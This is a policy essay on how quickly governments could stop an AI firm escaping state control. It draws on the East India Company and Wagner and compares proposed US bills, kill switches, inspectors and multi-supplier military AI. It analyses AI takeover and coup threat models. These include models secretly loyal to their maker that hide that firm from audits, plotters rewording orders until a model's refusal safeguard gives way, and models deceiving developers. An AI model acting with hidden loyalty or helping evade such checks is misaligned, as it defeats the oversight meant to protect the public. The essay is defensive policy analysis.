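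A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth roughly $320 for each American household. If an order to halt the firm halved its value, each household's share would fall by $160, which is probably too little to turn voters against the order. With the 50 percent stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, the loss would be $1,600, and people who counted on a yearly dividend might object more strongly.

Whether a stake helps the government control a firm depends on the rights that come with it. The Intel shares brought no seat on the board. A stake like that gives officials a reason to protect the firm's value but no new way to command the firm, so the firm gains leverage. A golden share gives the government leverage because it carries a veto. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates to a referee with a stake in the teams, according to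 CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

Officials can influence a company without owning any of it. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after letting him go over alleged misconduct. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports allegations that the White House lobbied intensely for his return. If the allegations are true, the government had enough leverage to help choose who ran the company, but used it to bring back the man Trump thought the country needed to stay ahead of China. Trump also personally held Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. A spokesman said that outside institutions manage his investments, and denied any conflict of interest.

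Ordinary investors now have money in frontier AI too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael said on television that the firm was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares, which had closed at $97.17, were sliding back towards their $83 offer price, and that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon complained about the timing. It is impossible to tell how much Michael's remarks affected the price. Wide ownership gives both sides leverage, because officials can frighten a firm's investors but may also have to answer to them as voters.

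The industry's construction spending also gives firms leverage over the government. Herbst estimates this spending at about half of the US military's request for its next annual budget. A firm can threaten to cancel a data centre it hasn't started, and the builders, chip makers and power companies would lobby on its side. Once the data centre is built, the firm can't move it, so the government has the stronger position.

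### Elections and appointments

Two networks of political groups with AI money fought over regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Public First, which Dario Amodei helps to fund, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back, wants lighter rules and spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48.

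Those results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because much of it went to candidates who were likely to win anyway. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on ads for him. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good, and politicians may fear those voters more than the industry's money.

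Campaign money gives leverage to firms but not to the government, and it works best for blocking laws. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an opponent only has to keep 41 senators against a bill or persuade the president to veto it. The two campaign networks partly cancel each other out for now, but they wouldn't if all the firms disliked a proposed law.

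Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. His company SpaceX also sells the government rocket launches and AI for classified networks. According to Herbst, Hegseth named Musk to help lead a Pentagon technology project with Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril is also a contractor.

Others have moved between the industry and the state. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force was a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and in 2025 the Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time officers. These moves can bring expertise to a government that lacks it, but they also give the firms sympathetic officials. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may also go easy on it. Background doesn't determine how anyone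 will behave, though. Michael, who led the campaign against Anthropic, used to be an executive at Uber.

### The East India Company

The British East India Company received its royal charter in 1600 and soon began buying support in London. In the 1690s a parliamentary inquiry found that it had paid large bribes to keep its privileges. In 1744 it lent the government £1 million in return for a longer charter. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had made fortunes in its service bought seats there. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal. By 1803 its army had between 200,000 and 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's, according to Herbst.

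Parliament first took some control of the East India Company in 1773, when the company could not pay its debts, including customs duties it owed the government. Famine in Bengal, the cost of its wars and a European banking crisis had left it short of money. Ministers lent it £1.4 million. In exchange, the Regulating Act put a governor-general and council in charge of its Indian territories and made the directors show ministers their correspondence.

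Ten years later the politician Charles James Fox tried to hand the company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Commons passed his bill, but the company campaigned against it, and the Lords rejected it after King George III made clear that he would treat its supporters as enemies. William Pitt's milder act of 1784 set up a Board of Control through which ministers could direct the company's political and military affairs, while the directors kept control of its trade and most of its appointments.

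In 1833 Parliament passed an act ending the East India Company's commercial business. Tea taxes then supplied about a tenth of British government revenue, but other merchants could import tea just as well and wanted the China trade. The act still left the company governing India for another twenty years and guaranteed its shareholders 10.5 percent a year, paid from Indian taxes.

A revolt by its own army finally ended the East India Company's rule in India. The revolt began in May 1857, when the company's Indian soldiers rebelled at Meerut, and it spread across northern India. British troops and the Indian regiments that stayed loyal took more than a year to defeat it. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

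Parliament took 85 years to go from its first serious controls on the East India Company to a takeover. It acted in response to bankruptcy in 1773, scandal and misgovernment in 1784, commercial rivals in 1833 and a military disaster in 1858, but never because of the size of the company's army. The company's charter expired unless Parliament voted to renew it, which gave Parliament an advantage because a deadlock would have hurt the company. An AI firm needs no charter and can carry on if Congress is deadlocked.

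*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares the power of today's technology giants to the company's, but accepts that they lack its armies. The comparison helps explain how a state can tolerate a private power that makes it money, but it is less useful for judging a threat to the state itself, because the company's soldiers were months away by sea and never threatened London.

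### Wagner

A state with few vetoes can also let a private army grow, as Russia did. Russian law didn't permit private military companies, but from 2014 the Kremlin let Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who held state catering contracts, finance one called Wagner. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries while officials denied any connection. In 2022 the state let him recruit in prisons. American officials estimated that by December of that year Wagner had about 50,000 men in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. President Putin later said the state had paid 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, to maintain the force for a year.

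Prigozhin spent months publicly insulting the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and accusing him of withholding ammunition. The Kremlin tolerated this while Wagner was fighting for Bakhmut. Wagner announced the city's capture on 20 May 2023. Three weeks later the ministry ordered Wagner and similar units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. The timing suggests the state acted when it needed him less, though the ministry also had its own long quarrel with him.

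Prigozhin refused, and on 23 June he accused the ministry of attacking his camps. By the next morning his men had occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving towards Moscow. They shot down several aircraft and killed the crews. Few regular soldiers joined them or tried to stop them. Putin called the mutiny treason. That evening Prigozhin turned back, by his own account 200 kilometres from Moscow, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal. The state dropped the charges and let him leave for Belarus. His men could join him there, go home or sign with the ministry.

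Wagner then surrendered more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, by the ministry's count. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, along with Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. The Kremlin denied responsibility, while American officials thought somebody had probably caused an explosion on board. Two days after the crash, Putin ordered fighters in such groups to swear loyalty to the state. The ministry and the national guard took in many of the men, and a new ministry force, the Africa Corps, gradually took over most of Wagner's work in Africa.

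### Armies that could split

Britain and Russia each tolerated a private army because it was useful, and both recovered control partly because the armies were made up of people. In 1857 most of the East India Company's soldiers in southern and western India did not rebel, so Britain could use one part of its army against another. After the Crown took over from the company, about 10,000 of the company's European soldiers, angry that they were offered no bounty for changing employer, took their discharge and went home. Wagner's men could weigh a pardon and a salary against a battle for Moscow. Their commanders had families in Russia, and British intelligence reportedly believed that the security services had threatened those families.

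Pardons and fear for relatives can sway soldiers but not machines, so a government facing an automated army could bargain only with the few people who controlled it. That might make the army easier to stop, because arresting those people or taking their access codes could disable all of it at once. But if the machines were programmed to continue after an arrest, there would be no soldiers in the ranks to change sides. The force would also be harder to absorb. Russia could put experienced fighters under new officers, but a state that captured a firm's robots might be unable to run them without the firm's engineers and software.

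Neither Britain nor Russia relied on its private army's tools to fight that army. A government whose intelligence and planning ran on a firm's models might have to use them against that firm, or go without them when it most needed them. The 220 days it took to remove Claude indicate the size of this problem in 2026.

### Measuring dependence and willingness

A government could measure its dependence on a firm by switching off that firm's models across a whole department for two weeks without warning. Auditors would record which work stopped, how soon other models took over and what the interruption cost. If nearly everything recovered within days, the department could risk acting against the firm on fairly weak evidence. If operations failed, or officials cancelled the exercise because it was too risky, the firm would already have strong leverage over them.

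Willingness is harder to test, because officials may be able to do without a firm and still want to keep it. The best evidence would be how they treat similar misconduct by a favoured supplier and by a firm they don't need. One such comparison may be under way. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI, which supplies the military, and Anthropic, which the Department of War had just stopped using. If the commission penalised both for similar failures, dependence would look less dangerous. If it penalised only Anthropic without good reason, a firm planning to escape control would have an incentive to become a favoured military supplier first.

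## Proposals for control that is fast and still accountable

Officials who depend on a firm may hesitate to stop it even when they have the power. Many current proposals therefore aim to settle in advance who must act and on what evidence, so that less depends on how officials feel about a particular company. Some would help a government notice danger or reach a decision sooner. Others are meant to keep anyone, in a firm or in the government, from commanding all the armed machines at once.

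### Inspectors inside the firms

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. At present, officials get at best 30 days' notice of a release, and may never see a model that a company uses only internally. Dario Amodei's outline for a law, published on 30 November, also includes evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

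The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The regulator moves them to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Other bills rely on private auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies its strictest rules to companies that have taken in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each would have to hire a licensed auditor, who could see unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. But because each company would hire its own auditor, an auditor who reported a company might lose it as a client.

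Third Way's *Check Before Launch* counts private auditors and CAISI, the federal testing body, among the strongest options. Both would need staff who are hard to find. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into private industry.

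Testing a model's capabilities may not reveal what the chief executive has asked it to do. To detect a private army, inspectors would need to see which internal projects use the most computing power and who can give the models orders.

Firms could also be required to report problems themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require this for stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* says it is good that most of these duties apply before anyone has been hurt, but notes that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. This gap is serious because a firm planning to escape control wouldn't report itself, and its staff might be the only people who knew of the plan.

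Some auditing may begin without a law. The voluntary accord that the heads of six companies signed in September includes internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December.

### Acting first and going to court within days

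A government can decide faster if the law already gives an official the power to issue an order. To limit abuse, the law can define what triggers the power, make each order expire, and require a judge to review it soon after it takes effect.

Congress has already let the government act first and face review afterward. In an emergency, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general start wiretapping a suspected spy at once, but he must apply to a special court within seven days or stop. That court normally hears only the government's side, and it approved nearly every application in its first three decades, so fast review can become a formality. But a court reviewing an order against an AI firm would also hear from the firm, which could afford excellent lawyers.

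An emergency order could take effect on one person's decision and expire unless several bodies renew it. Each body could then end the order by doing nothing, but none could protect the firm by blocking it at the start. South Africa's constitution limits states of emergency in this way. They end after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends them, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent.

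An expiry date achieves much less if the official who issued the order can also renew it. American presidents have to renew a national emergency every year, but they can do so alone. They have extended President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades.

### What the American bills would allow

LawAI argues that Congress should create a legal power designed for AI, because the June export order against Anthropic was improvised and gave the firm no due process. In 2026, members of Congress put forward three major bills that would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not so far put his name to the revision. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, as Targeted News Service reported on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Anthropic also circulated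 its own bill, which Politico published in October.

| Measure | Who could block a model | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | At once if the danger can't wait | A quick hearing inside the department, then the federal courts in Washington |
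| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Assessments by independent auditors | Before release, since no model could go out without approval | An ordinary suit against a federal agency, unless Congress provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders almost as soon as the bill becomes law; most other measures 18 months later | The sponsors promise due process |
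| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few listed causes | As soon as the judge rules | The judge decides before any halt, and the losing side can appeal |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the design of a quick order with an end date. The Secretary's first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and he could renew it only with a new finding. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the firm wouldn't have to prove its model safe. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

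These limits are looser than they look. Forty-five days is two and a half times as long as the June export order lasted, and the same Secretary makes both the first finding and the fresh one. But had the bill been in force in June, he would have had to tell Anthropic and Congress what the danger was and what would end the order. Anthropic said that month that it received no such details in writing.

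The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent more improvised orders like June's, but it would leave the country relying on one department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint, without Senate confirmation, the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the auditors.

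CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The government would therefore have needed a court's approval to issue the June order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other firms had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

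Six weeks later, Amodei's outline went much further than his company's draft. It calls for risk assessments before a firm trains a powerful model or uses it internally, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before the firm uses a new model to help build its successor. The wait would slow the firm down, lengthening the response window by two or three months for each generation of models. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let CAISI limit how fast a firm's capabilities grow. Hashim and his colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

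Enforcement gets less attention, though a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep a working way to cut off users and shut a model down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Homeland Security Secretary could order anything from slowing a model to stopping it completely, and the firm would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider. This would work well against a model that had escaped its developer's control, but it might not work at all against a developer who wanted to escape the government's control, because the developer would operate the shutdown mechanism.

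The proposals also differ on whether federal law should override state laws. In June OpenAI suggested what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Its framework would also have CAISI measure how far AI was improving itself, and would prepare the country for biological and cyber attacks. The July FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on these subjects. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

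A single national rule is simpler for companies. But if only federal officials can enforce the rules, a president who is friendly with a firm can protect it by telling those officials to do nothing. A president has less control over state enforcement because he can't dismiss a governor, such as California's.

### An army that fits no definition

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on a definition of catastrophic risk much like the one in California's SB 53. Neither definition would cover a chief executive who used an obedient model to design and build a million ordinary attack drones. Anthropic's shorter list of dangers wouldn't cover this either. The MONITOR Act would require approval for a release, so it wouldn't apply if the executive used the model without releasing it.

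The SAFE AI Act might cover the drones, because its evaluators would examine models before internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power for any "serious and immediate danger". That wording is broad enough to include a private army, but also to let a president use the power against a company he dislikes.

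Police could already get a warrant to search a careless firm's factory, because making bombs without federal registration is a crime. A careful firm would avoid this by holding a weapons licence, or by making unarmed machines that it could arm later. Congress could write a narrower trigger for this case, such as undisclosed production of autonomous machines above a certain number, or refusal to let inspectors see what a factory makes. Officials could check both without guessing what the executive intended.

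### More than one supplier, and machines that refuse

Buying military AI from several companies would keep one company's hidden loyalty from affecting every weapon. If each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, relying on a single supplier gives plotters a 5 percent chance of controlling the whole automated army. If four independent suppliers each provide a quarter of it, the chance that plotters control more than half falls to about 1 in 2,000.

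But the chance that at least one of the four is compromised is about 19 percent. Tom Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, so a quarter could be enough too. Using several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the loyal machines will oppose the disloyal ones, and commanders would have to instruct them to do so in advance. The suppliers also have to be independent. If all four wrote their software with the same company's coding agents, one hidden flaw could end up in all four systems.

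Carl Shulman's idea of automated forces that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must, would work against a plotter in the government as well as one in a firm. But thousands of copies of one model may all respond to an order in the same way, whereas human officers each decide for themselves. A plotter with a private copy could try different wordings until one worked, then use it on all the copies at once. Using models from several suppliers would make this harder, as would automatically sending a record of every refusal to people outside the chain of command.

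Wrongly refused orders would create pressure to weaken the safeguard. If an army gave its machines 100,000 lawful orders a day and they refused one in a thousand, commanders would face 100 false refusals a day, some of them in battle. Commanders would soon ask for an override, and whoever held it could use it for an unlawful order. Congress could allow an override abroad and forbid it at home, where delays would usually cause fewer deaths and the danger of a coup is greatest.

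American law currently discourages suppliers from building such refusals on their own, because the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic treated deliberately shaping what a product will do as "manipulating" it. Suppliers would be much safer if Congress required the refusals and specified what they must cover. Such a law would also answer Palmer Luckey's objection that company executives shouldn't set limits for an elected government.

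A commission could carry out the joint audits by rival parties that Shulman wants. It might have three members from each of the two main parties and need five of the six votes to change the rules built into military AI. At least two members from each party would have to agree, so neither party could secretly make the machines loyal to itself. The commission would often deadlock, but that matters less here than in lawmaking because the old rules would stay in force.

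Amodei would go further than a refusal rule by banning fully autonomous weapons at home and letting a court or legal panel switch them off. A court-controlled off switch would be a strong check on a president who ignored the ban. It would also be an obvious target, because a foreign enemy or a firm that stole the codes could disarm the army just before attacking. The risk would be smaller if the switch worked only on machines inside the country and needed codes from two separate bodies. In June, Schiff proposed different limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance by the military, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

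### A single project

Some people propose putting all frontier AI development into one public project. Its managers would know what the most advanced models could do, and the government could stop work by instructing its own staff. There would be only one set of weights to protect from theft, and domestic companies would not be racing each other. In principle, the government could notice a problem and decide on a response within days.

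But the project would replace several companies that might defy the state with a single director who might do so, or with a president who controlled the country's only advanced AI. Forethought's warning about coups applies most strongly here. The speed also depends on the people in charge wanting to stop, and they would have the most to gain from continuing.

An AI project shared between allies could let foreign governments veto any one leader's decisions. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Western countries founded in 1964, worked a little like this. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes but still needed some support from its partners on important decisions. An AI project of five governments might let any two halt a training run and require four to approve a military use.

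These votes would mean little if every data centre were in one country, because that country could seize them by force. The members could spread the data centres among themselves, or divide the codes needed to run the models. Both methods would slow the project and give spies more targets. A rival state outside the project would still be racing, and might speed up.

### Governments that use AI themselves

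AI could help officials keep up with the firms they watch. It could compare chip sales, electricity contracts, patents and job advertisements across thousands of companies, then draft the written findings that a court would want. The officials in the earlier hypothetical took five months to work out what a firm's orders for robot parts meant, and software might do most of that work in days. But AI can't replace a senator's vote or make an official willing to take the blame for a mistake.

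The main objection is that this would make the government even more dependent on the firms. The Department of War took 220 days to stop using Claude, and an inspectorate built around one company's model could be similarly slow to replace it. The inspectorate would also face a conflict of interest that a hospital or tax office wouldn't, since a model secretly loyal to its maker could omit that company from a list of suspects.

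An inspectorate could avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Such models are months behind the frontier, but comparing purchase records doesn't require the newest model. The inspectorate could also have rival firms' models search the same records separately. Auditors could plant fake suspicious orders in the data, some under each firm's name, and check whether any model missed its own firm's orders more often than the other models did.

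### Six months left

Suppose the government finds that a firm is automating weapons production and that nobody will be able to stop it after six months (183 days). Officials need 30 days to confirm what the factories are for and, as in the earlier hypothetical, four months (122 days) to shut them. That leaves 31 days to decide. Congress took 50 days to enact the TikTok law, so a new law enacted just as fast would come 19 days too late.

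The scenario assumes that Congress had already passed one of three measures and had widened its trigger to cover a private army. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE versions, the Commerce Secretary decides in three days. Under Anthropic's version, a judge decides in 17 to 30 days. That range comes from the action against Anthropic, which Judge Rita Lin took 17 days to suspend, while the appeals court took 30 days to rule on the same request. With evaluators already in the firm, officials confirm the danger in seven days.

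| Measure | Step it shortens | Days to spare | Who could still block it | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER-style order | Deciding | 28 | The Secretary, by not acting, and later the courts | A president threatens a firm that won't help him break the law |
| Anthropic's court order | Deciding, but by less | 1 to 14 | The Secretary, the judge and the appeals court | The firm uses the hearing to gain time and learn what officials know |
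| SAFE-style evaluators and emergency order | Noticing and deciding | 51 | The Secretary, and any court that hears the firm's case | Evaluators pass secrets to a favoured rival or report on the president's critics |

The FRONTIER order would have to last the 122 days that officials need to shut the plants. The first and final orders together run for 135 days, so the Secretary could finish without a renewal. A judge who suspended the order for more than four weeks would let the firm escape. A court could reduce this danger by hearing the case within days while the order stayed in force. Until it ruled, it could also let officials keep the plants closed but forbid them to take anything.

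The SAFE evaluators might also have noticed the project months earlier, which would help more than the 23 days they save here. But if Congress had passed the bill within the past 18 months, the evaluators might not have arrived yet, and the government would be left with 28 days, as under FRONTIER.

None of these measures shortens the time needed to shut the plants, which is two-thirds of the time available. The orders also apply to models, not factories. If the factories can't run without the firm's central model, a cloud provider that obeyed the order could stop them in a day. If each robot carries its own copy of the model, people would have to enter the factories to stop them. Officials could prepare for both cases by signing agreements with power and cloud companies beforehand and practising a shutdown with the police and the army. Much of this preparation needs no new law.

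All three measures also require the Commerce Secretary to act. The secretary may depend on the firm or fear the president, and the president can dismiss the secretary. Congress could let other officials issue an emergency order, such as the attorney general or the head of an independent inspectorate. If three officials each had an independent 80 percent chance of acting in a real emergency, the chance that at least one acted would be over 99 percent. But if each also had a 5 percent chance of issuing an abusive order, the chance of at least one such order would rise to 14 percent. A country that gave more people the power to issue an order would therefore need a court that could quickly end an abusive one.
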